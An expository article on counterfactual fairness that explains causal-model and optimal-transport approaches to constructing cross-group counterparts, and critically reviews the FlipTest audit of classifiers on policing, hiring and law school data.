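# Counterfactual fairness through distributional transport: flip tests and fair adaptation of predictors

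## Asking how a person would have been treated in another group

Counterfactual fairness requires an automated decision model, such as a lender's or an employer's, to make the same prediction about each person as it would have if they had belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Nobody observes the same applicant as both a woman and a man, so applying the standard means constructing the missing version of the applicant. One family of methods does this using data on the other group. They move a person's features, such as education or salary, from their place in one group's distribution to a corresponding place in the other's. Auditors can use the result to test a finished classifier, which sorts people into categories such as "hire" and "reject", and developers can use it to rewrite the data before training a model.

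The sensitive attribute A is the group variable that should not unfairly affect the decision, and it takes the values 0 and 1. X stands for a person's other features, Y for the outcome to predict (such as whether a borrower repays a loan), and Ŷ for the model's prediction.

### Why changing the recorded group fails

Changing the entry for gender in an applicant's record and running the model again reveals nothing if the model doesn't use that entry. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) gives the example of a hiring classifier that uses only hair length and work experience, both of which correlate with gender in the synthetic data. The classifier can still reject women at a higher rate, because these two features carry much of the same information as gender.

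Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data has the same problem and can even create unfairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a car insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge them. An insurer that knows both race and colour can work out how much of a driver's preference for red comes from aggression.

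The altered record may also describe nobody real. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. He is fairly typical, but changing only the entry for sex produces a record of a very unusual woman. A model's output on such a record is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use, because its training data included few or no people like that.

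### Causal models and the definition of counterfactual fairness

If other features have to change along with the group, we need a way to decide which ones change and by how much. Kusner and colleagues use a causal model. The first part of the model is a causal graph, a diagram without loops that has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) uses a small graph for lending, in which sex affects education and salary, education affects salary, and all three may affect whether the person repays a loan. Education and salary are mediators here, features that the sensitive attribute influences and that influence the outcome. Car colour in the insurance example is not a mediator, since red paint doesn't cause accidents, but it still carries information about the group.

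A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The noise terms, written U, represent everything else about the person that matters. Intervening on A means replacing its equation with a fixed value while keeping all other equations and the person's noise terms unchanged.

Computing a counterfactual then takes three steps. In the red-car story, suppose for illustration that a driver's taste for red cars is X = 2A + U, where U is aggressiveness, and that one driver has A = 1 and X = 5.

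1. Infer the noise from what is known about the person. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3. (The textbook name for this step is abduction.)
2. Change the attribute, setting A to 0.
3. Recompute the features from the equations. The driver's taste for red would have been X = 0 + 3 = 3.

An insurer that prices by X alone would have based this driver's price on 3 instead of 5, so its pricing depends on race. An insurer that prices by X − 2A uses 3 in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues show that in such a linear model, an ordinary regression of accidents on both A and X is equivalent to a regression on U and is therefore fair in their sense, but that it stops being fair if A is removed.

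In general the observed features may not pin down the noise exactly. The first step then gives a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual features have a distribution as well. That is why the definition compares probabilities. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

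Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction after an intervention that sets A to a′. Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual features and group. The equation means that, given these facts, the distribution of the person's prediction would be the same if their group had been different.

Any predictor passes if it uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or through other variables, but there may be no such variables. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem in survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The data record race, sex, entrance exam score, earlier grade average and first-year law grades. They judged that race and sex affect all of the scores, so a fair predictor could not use any of them directly. One of their two fair predictors uses an unobserved "knowledge" variable, which they estimate from the scores. The other uses what remains of each score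 after subtracting the part that race and sex predict.

Both models lost some accuracy in predicting first-year grades. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the remainders model, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that only dropped race and sex. This is a modest loss for a fair predictor, if one accepts the structural equations. Deciding whether to accept them is harder, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, including data from experiments. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating the untestable parts of a model as conjecture.

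### Demographic parity, and why it is a different requirement

A much older kind of criterion needs no causal model. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1) for every y.

For yes/no decisions, statistical parity, as *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls it, means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Anyone with a list of decisions and group labels can check it, but it doesn't restrict which members of a group receive the favourable decisions. The paper describes a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their later failure can justify excluding the rest. This is plainly unfair even though the rates are equal. Kusner and colleagues raise a similar worry about any criterion that constrains only averages, since a model could satisfy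 it while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

The two criteria are logically connected, though how closely has been disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity when the noise is independent of the sensitive attribute. Such a predictor gives the same results whichever value A takes, and the two groups have the same distribution of noise, so they must have the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a version of this result for university admissions, assuming that no hidden factor confounds the relationships. Under that assumption, unequal overall admission rates are enough to refute counterfactual fairness. This is a drawback, because women at Berkeley often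 applied to departments that admitted few people, and many would not count the resulting gap as discrimination.

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. In their proof, they declare the predictor's output to be the person's unobserved noise and define a new predictor that returns this noise unchanged. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 definition, correctly objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that defining a quantity for a proof does not make it a cause of anything. The construction shows only that the predictor is fair under some causal model, which may not be the one that generated the person's data.

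Silva's counterexample, restated here with salaries, shows what is missing. Suppose women's salaries (in thousands) are normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 5, and men's with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. A predictor scores each person by the number of standard deviations between their salary and their own group's mean, so a woman who earns 45 scores 1. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

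The score she would have had as a man depends on how strongly a person's salary as a woman is correlated with their salary as a man. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, her salary as a man has mean 50 + 10ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 1, she would have earned exactly 60 and scored 1 again, so the predictor treats her fairly. If ρ is 0.5, she would have earned 55 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7, and her average score would have been only 0.5. If ρ is 0, her actual salary gives no information about her salary as a man. The data determine both means and both standard deviations, but they can never determine ρ because each person appears in them only once.

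### Transport between groups

De Lara and colleagues regard the need for a fully specified causal model as the main obstacle to using counterfactuals in practice. They start instead from the distribution of features in each group, which anyone with the data can estimate, and look for a sensible way to pair members of one group with members of the other. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, trace the mathematics of such pairings to a 1781 memoir in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort.

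A transport map is a function T that maps each member of one group to a point in feature space so that the resulting points follow the other group's distribution. For example, if X follows the women's distribution, T(X) must follow the men's. A person's counterpart is the point T maps them to.

Such a function does not always exist. Suppose every woman in a firm earns 40, while half of the men earn 35 and half earn 55. A function must send every woman to the same salary, so it cannot reproduce the men's two salaries. The remedy, introduced by Leonid Kantorovich in 1942, is to allow a person several counterparts, each with a probability. This gives a coupling, which is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow one group's distribution and whose second members follow the other's. In the firm, the coupling pairs each woman with salaries of 35 and 55, with probability one half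 each. Real data often require couplings because they contain many categories and repeated values.

Between any two groups there are usually a great many couplings, and most are useless for judging fairness. One of them pairs every woman with a man drawn at random. It satisfies the definition, but as De Lara and colleagues point out, the counterpart then has nothing to do with the person. To select something better one needs a cost c(x, x′), a number that says how different two people are. Optimal transport chooses the coupling π with the lowest average cost:

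minimise the average of c(x, x′) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from π.

Black and colleagues minimise the total distance between partners because an auditor needs to compare similar people. If a firm hires a man with 20 years of relevant experience over a woman with none, nobody would take that as a sign of sex discrimination. Such a comparison is informative only if the two people are alike in what matters for the job. Minimising the total distance makes partners as similar overall as the difference between the groups allows.

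With a single numerical feature, the solution takes a simple form: it matches people by rank. A tiny case shows why. Take two women earning 30 and 50 and two men earning 40 and 80. Matching lower with lower and higher with higher moves the salaries by 10 and 30, a total of 40. The crossed matching moves them by 50 and 10, a total of 60. Chewi and colleagues prove the general result. Let F₁ be the distribution function of women's salaries, which gives the share of women who earn at most a given amount, and let F₀ be the same function for men. The optimal map from women to men is

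T(x) = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)).

The inner function finds the woman's rank among women. The outer one, the inverse distribution function or quantile function, finds the salary with that rank among men. With one feature, the same map is optimal for the absolute difference in salary, for its square, and for every other strictly convex function of the difference. The formula requires a source distribution in which no single value has positive probability. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that if many people share exactly the same value, matching by rank can split them among several destinations, and a coupling must replace the map.

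For two normal distributions the formula reduces to arithmetic, which *Transport away your problems* (2021) gives as

T(x) = μ₀ + σ₀ (x − μ₁)/σ₁,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. Take the salaries from above. A woman who earns 45 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, which puts her at about the 84th percentile of women. The man at the same percentile earns 50 + 10 × 1 = 60, and he is her counterpart.

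Changing only the entry for sex would have compared her with a man on 45, who is at about the 31st percentile of men. Adding the average gap of 10 to her salary would have given 55. Rank matching changes salaries by different amounts at different salary levels, because men's salaries are more spread out. It raises one woman's salary from 40 to 50 and another's from 50 to 70, leaves a salary of 30 unchanged, and lowers a salary of 25 to 20.

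The earlier calculation also gave 60 for ρ = 1. This is the salary this woman would have had as a man only if we assume that her rank would have stayed the same, an assumption called quantile preservation. Without that assumption, 60 is still the salary of a man with the same rank among men as she has among women.

### Where the approach came from

In 2011, Dwork and colleagues had already proposed transporting one group onto another. Their main idea was that people who are similar, according to a public measure of distance between individuals, should be treated similarly. This rule allows two groups to have different outcomes if they are far apart on that measure. For cases where society wants parity anyway, they suggested first transporting the disadvantaged group onto the other group at the smallest total distance, while keeping similar members of the transported group close together.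 The classifier then needs to be optimised only for the other group, and each transported person receives the average treatment of the people they are matched with. This preserves similar treatment within each group and gives parity between the groups, up to a chosen tolerance. They also mention a philosophy of affirmative action that fits rank matching well. If unequal access to resources has kept people from developing their potential, one of the strongest members of the disadvantaged group is better compared with one of the strongest members of the other group than with whoever has the nearest raw scores.

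A separate line of work began from American discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court stopped an employer from requiring intelligence tests and high school diplomas for hiring because these requirements excluded one race much more often, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed repairing the data before training a model on them. Their procedure keeps each person's rank within their own group and replaces the raw value with the value at that rank in a distribution midway between the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.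 After a full repair, the feature no longer contains any information about the person's group. Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately and make no claim about what anyone's score would have been in the other group.

Two papers made that claim, or something close to it, in 2019. In June, Black and colleagues introduced the flip test, which uses optimal transport to pair people across groups and examines those whose classification differs from their counterpart's (the flipset). De Lara and colleagues credit them as the first to replace causal reasoning about counterfactuals with optimal transport. In November, Plečko and Meinshausen introduced fair adaptation, which keeps the causal graph and replaces the features of one group with estimated counterparts in a baseline group, one variable at a time. The two approaches require different amounts of causal knowledge to construct a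 counterpart. Later work has tried to combine them. For instance, *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) builds optimal transport maps that follow the order of the causal graph.

Besides the law school survey, two datasets recur in the experiments. The COMPAS data contain demographic details and criminal histories of US defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The Adult data contain 48,842 records with 14 attributes each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

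## The flip test: comparing a classifier's decisions on matched people

The flip test applies optimal transport to a finished classifier. An auditor needs data on members of both groups and the ability to run the classifier on chosen inputs, but not its code or a causal model. Black and colleagues presented the test in January 2020 at FAT*, a conference on fairness in computing. They assume that the developers are not trying to evade an audit, and would like the auditors to include someone who knows the field and the people the classifier will affect.

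### From matched pairs to flipsets

Let h be a classifier that returns 1 or 0, let S be a sample from one group (women, say), and let G be a map that sends each woman to a counterpart in the men's distribution. The test has five steps.

1. Learn G from samples of the two groups.
2. Run the classifier on each woman x and on her counterpart G(x).
3. Collect the women whose result differs from their counterpart's, and separate them by the direction of the difference.
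4. Compare the sizes of these two sets, and compare their members with women in general.
5. Average the differences between these women and their counterparts, feature by feature.

The women collected in step 3 are the flipset, which has a positive and a negative part:

F⁺(h, G) = {x in S : h(x) > h(G(x))}

F⁻(h, G) = {x in S : h(x) < h(G(x))}

If 1 means "hire", the positive flipset contains the women the classifier hires but whose counterparts it rejects. The negative flipset contains the women it rejects but whose counterparts it hires. "Positive" refers only to the number the classifier returns, so if 1 means "high risk of violence", the people in the positive flipset are the ones the classifier may be harming.

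Step 4 can reveal a subgroup that the auditor had not thought to examine. For example, if the women in the negative flipset have much shorter hair than women in general, the classifier may be treating short-haired women worse.

Step 5 produces what Black and colleagues call a transparency report. For either flipset F, it consists of two averages for each feature:

(1/|F|) Σ (x − G(x)) and (1/|F|) Σ sign(x − G(x)),

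where the sums run over the members of F and the sign is +1, 0 or −1. The average difference shows how far a feature changes, and the average sign shows how consistently it changes in one direction. They can disagree. If three women differ from their counterparts by −6, +1 and +1 years of experience, the average difference is about −1.3 years, but the average sign is +1/3. The report ranks the features by the size of each average, and the features near the top are candidates for explaining the flips.

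### Learning the map with a neural network

With n women and n men, exact optimal transport pairs each woman with a different man at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms find this pairing, but they become slow for large samples, and the pairing provides no counterpart for a woman outside the sample. Black and colleagues therefore approximate the map with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator learns to tell it from real data.

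In the flip test, the generator G takes a real woman's features as input and returns her counterpart. The discriminator D assigns a number to every point, and its training lowers this number for real men and raises it for generated ones. The generator's training minimises

L_G = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x)).

The D term is small when the discriminator classifies the counterparts as real men. Black and colleagues added the cost term, which is small when the counterparts are close to the original people, and λ sets its weight. To compute the cost c, they add up the absolute differences between a person and their counterpart across all features and square the sum.

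If the generator reproduces the sample of men exactly, minimising this loss amounts to optimal transport. The D term is then the average of D over the real men, however the generator pairs them with women, so only the cost term can vary, and minimising the loss selects the pairing with the lowest cost. But a trained generator never reproduces the men exactly, so this argument motivates the loss without guaranteeing the result. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, object that the GAN is not guaranteed to approach the true optimal map as the data grow. They instead compute the exact matching on a sample and extend it smoothly to new people. They prove that this extension converges to the true map under mild conditions on the two distributions.

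Another reason Black and colleagues avoided the exact matching is that it changes a great deal from sample to sample. They tested this by mapping a multivariate normal distribution to itself, so that the correct counterpart of every point is the point itself. They fixed one point, drew the rest of the two 500-member samples 100 times, and recorded the point's counterpart each time. For a point at the centre, the counterparts varied far more under the exact matching than under the GAN. For a point away from the centre, the exact matching's counterparts were too close to the centre on average, and this error grew with the number of features. Their explanation is that the exact matching must send every person to somebody in the sample, and with many features there may be nobody suitable nearby.

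This result is a good reason to distrust exact matching on a few hundred people. It is weaker evidence that the GAN is accurate, because the correct answer in this experiment was to leave everybody in place, and the cost term rewards the generator for doing so. The extension by De Lara and colleagues is also unstable in small samples, since it agrees with the exact matching on everybody in the sample.

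### Equal flipsets and demographic parity

Black and colleagues prove that, for samples of equal size and an exact matching, the two flipsets have the same size if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity on the sample. Let m be the number of pairs in which the classifier hires both people. Then

hired women = |F⁺| + m,

hired men = |F⁻| + m.

The second line holds because each man is the counterpart of exactly one woman. Subtracting gives

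hired women − hired men = |F⁺| − |F⁻|,

so one side is zero exactly when the other is. With samples of equal size, equal numbers of hires mean equal hiring rates.

The proof doesn't require the matching to be optimal. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes generalise the result from samples to distributions, and their version holds for every map that carries one group's distribution to the other's. The difference in size between the flipsets is therefore the gap in hiring rates, which an auditor can compute without matching anyone. From the matching, the auditor also learns how many people flip in total and who they are.

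Suppose a firm hires 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. If both flipsets are empty, every woman receives the same decision as her counterpart, a man chosen for his similarity to her. If each flipset contains 20 women, 40 women receive a different decision from their counterparts, but this doesn't show in the hiring rates because the differences in the two flipsets cancel.

However, the number of people who flip depends on the cost function. Suppose two women have 2 and 4 years of experience and hair 6 and 4 inches long, and two men have 3 and 5 years of experience and hair 1 and 3 inches long. The firm hires anybody with at least 4 years of experience, so it hires the second woman and the second man. With the cost function of Black and colleagues, the lowest-cost matching pairs the two rejected people with each other and the two hired people with each other, so nobody flips. Its total cost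 is 40, compared with 52 for the alternative. If the auditor measures hair in centimetres instead, the alternative has the lower total cost (about 187 compared with 200). Both women then flip, one in each direction, even though the classifier is the same and ignores hair.

In most of their experiments, Black and colleagues rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. This removes the dependence on units but makes one standard deviation of hair length count as much as one standard deviation of experience, which nothing about hiring justifies. They say that the test works with whichever cost function suits the setting, and they do not claim to know the right one.

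Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that if a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups, some transport map matches each person to a counterpart with the same score. A large flipset for such a model therefore depends on the chosen matching, and how seriously to take it depends on how well that matching can be justified.

### Checking the learned maps

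Black and colleagues measured how many flips a faulty map produces by itself by building an artificial case that should have had none. They simulated 10,000 people in each of two groups and gave each person six features. Only three of the features had the same distribution in both groups, and the classifier could use only those three. They trained the classifier on random labels to make it as erratic as they could, so that a small error in the map would often change its output. Of the roughly 5,300 people it labelled 1, 167 flipped, as did 148 of the roughly 4,700 it labelled 0. Both rates are about 3%, which gives a rough noise level for the other experiments, though the GAN may make larger errors on real data with less regular distributions.

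As a further check, the researchers computed an exact matching on 2,000 people for each experiment and compared its average cost with the GAN's. The GAN's average cost was lower in four of the five comparisons. In the main test on the Chicago policing data, for example, it was 1.64, compared with 2.04 for the exact matching.

This should be impossible if both maps reach the same target, because the exact matching has the lowest transport cost by definition. One explanation is that the GAN lowered its cost by not moving people far enough to reach the target. The Chicago test gives some evidence for this. For a feature that measures the trend in a person's recent criminal activity, the cumulative distributions of the generated and the real white subjects differed by as much as 14 percentage points, while for most other features the largest difference was below 3 points. The other explanation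 is that using only 2,000 people inflated the cost of the exact matching. Two random samples from the same population always differ, so the cost of matching them is above zero even though the true cost is zero. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, and a low transport cost is not evidence that the GAN found a better map.

Black and colleagues trained a second GAN for each experiment, in the opposite direction. If G maps women to men exactly and G′ maps men back to women exactly, the two maps are inverses and produce the same flipped pairs. The researchers judge the results in the two directions consistent overall, but some of the differences are large enough to matter.

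### A policing model with a known bias

The Chicago Strategic Subject List contains arrest data that the city collected to predict who would be involved in a violent crime, as a victim or as a perpetrator. It gives each person a risk score from 0 to 500. Since earlier work had found no significant bias in models trained on these data, Black and colleagues built a biased one. Their classifier labels a person high risk when

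−53 · age + 25 · narcotics arrests > 65,

with both features rescaled. Narcotics arrests have a correlation of 0.12 with race in these data, and they are arguably a worse predictor of violence than arrests for violent offences, which the classifier ignores.

The classifier marked 3,683 of 41,560 black subjects as high risk. Of these, 1,290 had a white counterpart whom it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black subjects marked low risk had a white counterpart marked high risk. The people in the larger flipset were younger than black subjects in general and had more narcotics arrests. Gang affiliation, which the classifier does not use, was distributed similarly in both groups. Narcotics arrests came first in both rankings of the transparency report.

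The test found the planted bias. The imbalance between 1,290 and 4 mostly reflects the difference in high-risk rates between the two groups, which a simple count would also have found. More usefully, the test identified the feature responsible and the people most affected, using only the classifier's outputs. The size of the flipset is less certain, because exact maps would have flipped equal percentages in both directions. The map in the opposite direction flipped 815 of the 16,465 white subjects (4.9%) from low to high risk, while the original map flipped 3.1% of black subjects.

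Black and colleagues also tested for equalized odds, which requires a classifier's error rates to be equal across groups. For this test, they matched people only with others who had the same true outcome, meaning a risk score on the same side of a threshold of 345. Among people below the threshold, 499 black subjects flipped from high to low risk and none flipped from low to high. Above it, 216 flipped from high to low and 102 from low to high.

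The matching itself produced the 102 flips. Only 629 white subjects were above the threshold, all of them quite young, while the 5,335 black subjects above it varied much more in age. The map therefore had to match some older black subjects to younger white ones, and the classifier relies heavily on age. Black and colleagues warn that an auditor could mistake such flips for discrimination when two groups differ greatly. The map in the opposite direction gave 0 and 190 flips instead of 216 and 102, so neither pair of numbers is very reliable. Black and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small number of white subjects.

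### When the transparency report names the wrong feature

In a second Chicago experiment, the classifier used age, narcotics arrests and two counts of how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or an assault. Of 3,683 high-risk black subjects, 1,968 flipped, and nobody flipped the other way. The average differences pointed to three of the four features the classifier used. But the feature that changed most consistently was the trend in recent criminal activity, to which the classifier gave no weight.

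De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes show how this can happen with a two-feature example. The features have means −2 and −1 in the disadvantaged group and 2 and 1 in the other group, and the two distributions are otherwise identical. The optimal map therefore adds 4 to everyone's first feature and 2 to everyone's second. Suppose the classifier approves anyone whose second feature is above zero. Everyone in the negative flipset differs from their counterpart by −4 on the first feature and −2 on the second. The transparency report therefore ranks the first feature highest, even though the classifier ignores it, because the ranking reflects only how the groups differ.

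Their remedy is to compute the same averages for the whole group and subtract them. A feature then stands out only if it changes more, or less, for people who flip than for everybody else. In the example, the subtraction leaves zero for both features, correctly showing that the report contains no information about the classifier. This is a clear improvement and takes almost no computation, but it still cannot separate two features that vary together among the people who flip.

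### A hiring model with nearly equal rates

The hiring experiment uses synthetic data on hair length and work experience that Zachary Lipton and colleagues created to expose a weakness in some fair learning algorithms. Black and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 10,000 women and 10,000 men, using an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates. On a new sample of the same size, the hiring rates were 30% for women and 27% for men, so comparing group rates would have revealed little wrong.

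The flip test found 1,215 women whom the classifier hired while rejecting their counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring their counterparts. Together they make up 19% of the women. The 1,215 had longer hair and less experience than the average woman, and the 715 had shorter hair and more experience.

In the transparency report, the disadvantaged women had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their male counterparts, and their hair was 0.5 standard deviations longer. The advantaged women had 0.6 standard deviations less experience, but their hair was 1.6 standard deviations longer, which suggests that they were hired because of their hair. The classifier's weights, 1.4 for hair length and 1.2 for experience, confirm this. The classifier came close to equal hiring rates by rewarding long hair, which helps many women but harms short-haired women and most men.

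This is the strongest of the experiments because the test found something that isn't visible in group rates, and the weights confirmed it. The exact number of flips is less reliable. By the argument above, if 10,000 women were matched exactly with 10,000 men, the sizes of the flipsets would differ by the difference in hires, about 300. They differ by 500, so the men the GAN generated were less likely to be hired than real men. The map in the opposite direction gave 1,075 and 774 flips, a difference of 301, which agrees with the hiring rates.

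### Comparison with a causal model

Black and colleagues then compared their results with counterfactuals from the law school model of Kusner and colleagues. That model estimates each applicant's unobserved knowledge and generates the scores the applicant would have had if their race were different. The classifier used the scores, race and sex to predict whether a student would finish the first year in the top half of the class.

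With the causal counterfactuals, 811 black applicants flipped from the bottom half to the top half, and with the GAN, 835 did. Nobody flipped the other way under either method. The entrance exam ranked above grades in both transparency reports. The average difference in exam score between applicant and counterpart was 1.88 standard deviations with the causal model and 1.43 with the GAN's transport map. Black and colleagues conclude that the flip test can give results nearly identical to those from causal counterfactuals without needing a causal model.

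The experiment supports much less than that. The classifier placed no black applicants in the top half, so a black applicant flipped whenever their white counterpart was placed there. Under any exact matching, sensible or not, the share of black applicants who flip would equal the share of white applicants whom the classifier puts in the top half. The number of flips is therefore almost no evidence of whether the two methods pair a given person with similar counterparts. The flipsets suggest that they do not, since the black applicants in the GAN's flipset had higher grades and exam scores than those in the causal flipset.

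The reverse map also casts doubt on the figure of 835. It flipped 8,943 white applicants from the top half to the bottom half. The researchers trained the maps on 1,008 black and 14,649 white applicants, so about 83% of black applicants flipped in one direction and about 61% of white applicants flipped in the other. With exact maps, these shares would be equal.

Later work contains a similar agreement between methods. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) compares predictions for Black individuals with predictions for their counterparts under fair adaptation, ordinary optimal transport and sequential transport. The gaps are 0.381, 0.373 and 0.372 for a model that uses race, and 0.192, 0.182 and 0.182 for one that doesn't. This is reassuring about the group as a whole, but an average gap depends only on the overall distribution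 of the counterparts. If every method reproduces that distribution, the averages must agree even when the methods give each individual a different counterpart. (In some linear causal models the counterparts themselves also agree, which is a separate result.)

### People with the same record or people with the same rank

The last comparison is with FairTest, an auditing tool by Florian Tramèr and colleagues. FairTest repeatedly divides people into subgroups by their features and looks for those in which the classifier's output is strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute, so it compares people with similar feature values.

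Black and colleagues invented a case with one feature, the number of prior arrests. The average is 3 arrests in one group and 1 in the other. The classifier marks people with no arrests as low risk and those with two or more as high risk, and decides at random for those with exactly one. FairTest detected a correlation of 0.245 to 0.294 in the whole population, but the correlation was weaker in every subgroup it examined, because people with the same number of arrests are treated the same.

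The flip test matches people by rank within their group instead. Someone with one arrest in the group with fewer arrests is matched to someone with two to four arrests in the other group. (Black and colleagues state this with the groups reversed, which appears to be a slip.) Of 10,000 people in the group with more arrests, 2,572 flipped from high to low risk, and nobody flipped the other way. Each person who flipped had more arrests than their counterpart, by 1.44 on average. Given the two distributions, an exact matching would flip about 2,810 people, so the GAN missed some.

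Whether these flips are evidence of unfairness depends on what an arrest record measures. If arrests are a good guide to future crime, an auditor should compare people with equal records, and FairTest is the better tool. If one group has more arrests because the police watch it more closely, comparing people with equal ranks reveals bias in the data that comparing equal records would hide. Black and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend choosing the test to suit the setting, a choice the arrest data cannot settle.

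### What an auditor can conclude from a flip

Black and colleagues treat a flip as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination. The map may be wrong, and even a correct map shows only associations, so a feature at the top of the transparency report may only be correlated with the one the classifier uses. They suggest following up with more demanding methods that intervene on single features and measure how the output changes.

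A real difference in treatment may also be justified. American law permits some disparities if the employer can show a business necessity. The rejected women in the hiring experiment had less experience than their counterparts, so a domain expert has to judge whether experience is a fair criterion for the job. It may not be if earlier discrimination kept women from acquiring it.

Black and colleagues, however, see an advantage in not requiring causation. The law on disparate impact in the US and on indirect discrimination in the UK does not require that a person's group caused the decision. A classifier could therefore pass a test of counterfactual fairness even though a court would rule it unlawful. This argument supports using the flip test as a screening tool, but not reading a flip as a fact about what would have happened to a particular person.

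Several later methods address gaps in the original test. The flipset counts only decisions that change, so it misses a woman whose score is far below her counterpart's if both are above the threshold. Kim and colleagues measure the average absolute difference between the scores of matched people:

average of |f(x) − f(T(x))|,

where f is the model's score and T is the transport map. If f can only be 0 or 1, this is simply the share of people in the flipset. Categories such as occupation are another difficulty, because it is unclear how to measure the distance between two occupations. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) takes the approach of Black and colleagues as a starting point and extends it to such features.

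The flip test also gives each person only one counterpart, so a single unusual match can decide the result. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) instead compares groups of similar people. For a woman who complains of discrimination, it uses a causal model to construct her male counterfactual, finds real men who resemble him, and compares the decisions these men received with those received by women who resemble her. The auditor can then test whether the difference is statistically significant, which courts often want to know. However, this method again requires a causal model.

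Auditors still construct the comparison in very different ways, as two papers from 2026 show. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) examines credit decisions by matching applicants across groups only on financial features that ought to determine creditworthiness, and it does not claim that the matches are causal counterfactuals. The choice of features therefore builds a judgement about which differences are justified into the matching. Like FairTest, the method compares people with similar values of these features, so it does not test whether an income gap between the groups is itself fair.

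*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) returns to the simpler method of changing only the applicant's protected features. It sets them to the values of a privileged group and flags the decision if the score crosses the hiring threshold. The audit takes little enough computation to run on every application, and it produces a ranked list of cases for review. But it cannot flag anybody if the scoring model does not use the protected features, as in the hair-length example.

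## Which matching between groups counts as the right one

An auditor who pairs people differently can get different flips from the same classifier, as happened in the hair-length example when the units changed. The auditor therefore needs a reason to prefer one matching before reading a flip as unfair treatment. De Lara and colleagues start from the conditions any matching should meet, but these rule out few matchings.

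### Transport-based counterfactual models

A transport-based counterfactual model, as De Lara and colleagues define it, provides a coupling π(a′|a) for every ordered pair of groups. If women are group 1 and men are group 0, then π(0|1) pairs women with their possible counterparts among men. The couplings must meet three conditions:

1. In pairs drawn from π(a′|a), the first members follow the observed distribution of group a and the second members follow that of group a′.
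2. π(a|a) pairs everyone with themselves.
3. π(a|a′) contains the same pairs as π(a′|a), with the same probabilities but in reverse order.

The first condition keeps counterparts realistic, since women's counterparts taken together look exactly like the men in the data. The second means that nothing about a person changes if their group stays the same. The third makes the relation mutual, so two groups need only one coupling. The flip test does not guarantee this symmetry, because Black and colleagues trained a separate network for each direction. With three or more groups, the definition allows a person's counterpart in group 2 to have a counterpart in group 3 who is not the person's own counterpart there.

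A model is deterministic if everyone has exactly one counterpart in each other group, so that an invertible map can replace each coupling. Otherwise it is random. For example, three women might have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two men scores of 1 and 3. Matching by rank pairs the lowest-scoring woman with the lower-scoring man and the highest-scoring woman with the higher-scoring man, and splits the middle woman equally between the two men. In the other direction, the lower-scoring man's counterpart is the lowest-scoring woman with probability 2/3 and the middle woman with probability 1/3. If a classifier approves only people who score at least 2, it approves the middle woman but rejects the lower-scoring man, so she flips with probability 1/2.

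A matching can be random only because of the sample. For example, 260 women and 247 men cannot be paired one to one, even though the large populations they were drawn from may have a deterministic matching. The randomness can also reflect real uncertainty, and De Lara and colleagues point out that causal models also often allow several possible counterfactuals for one person.

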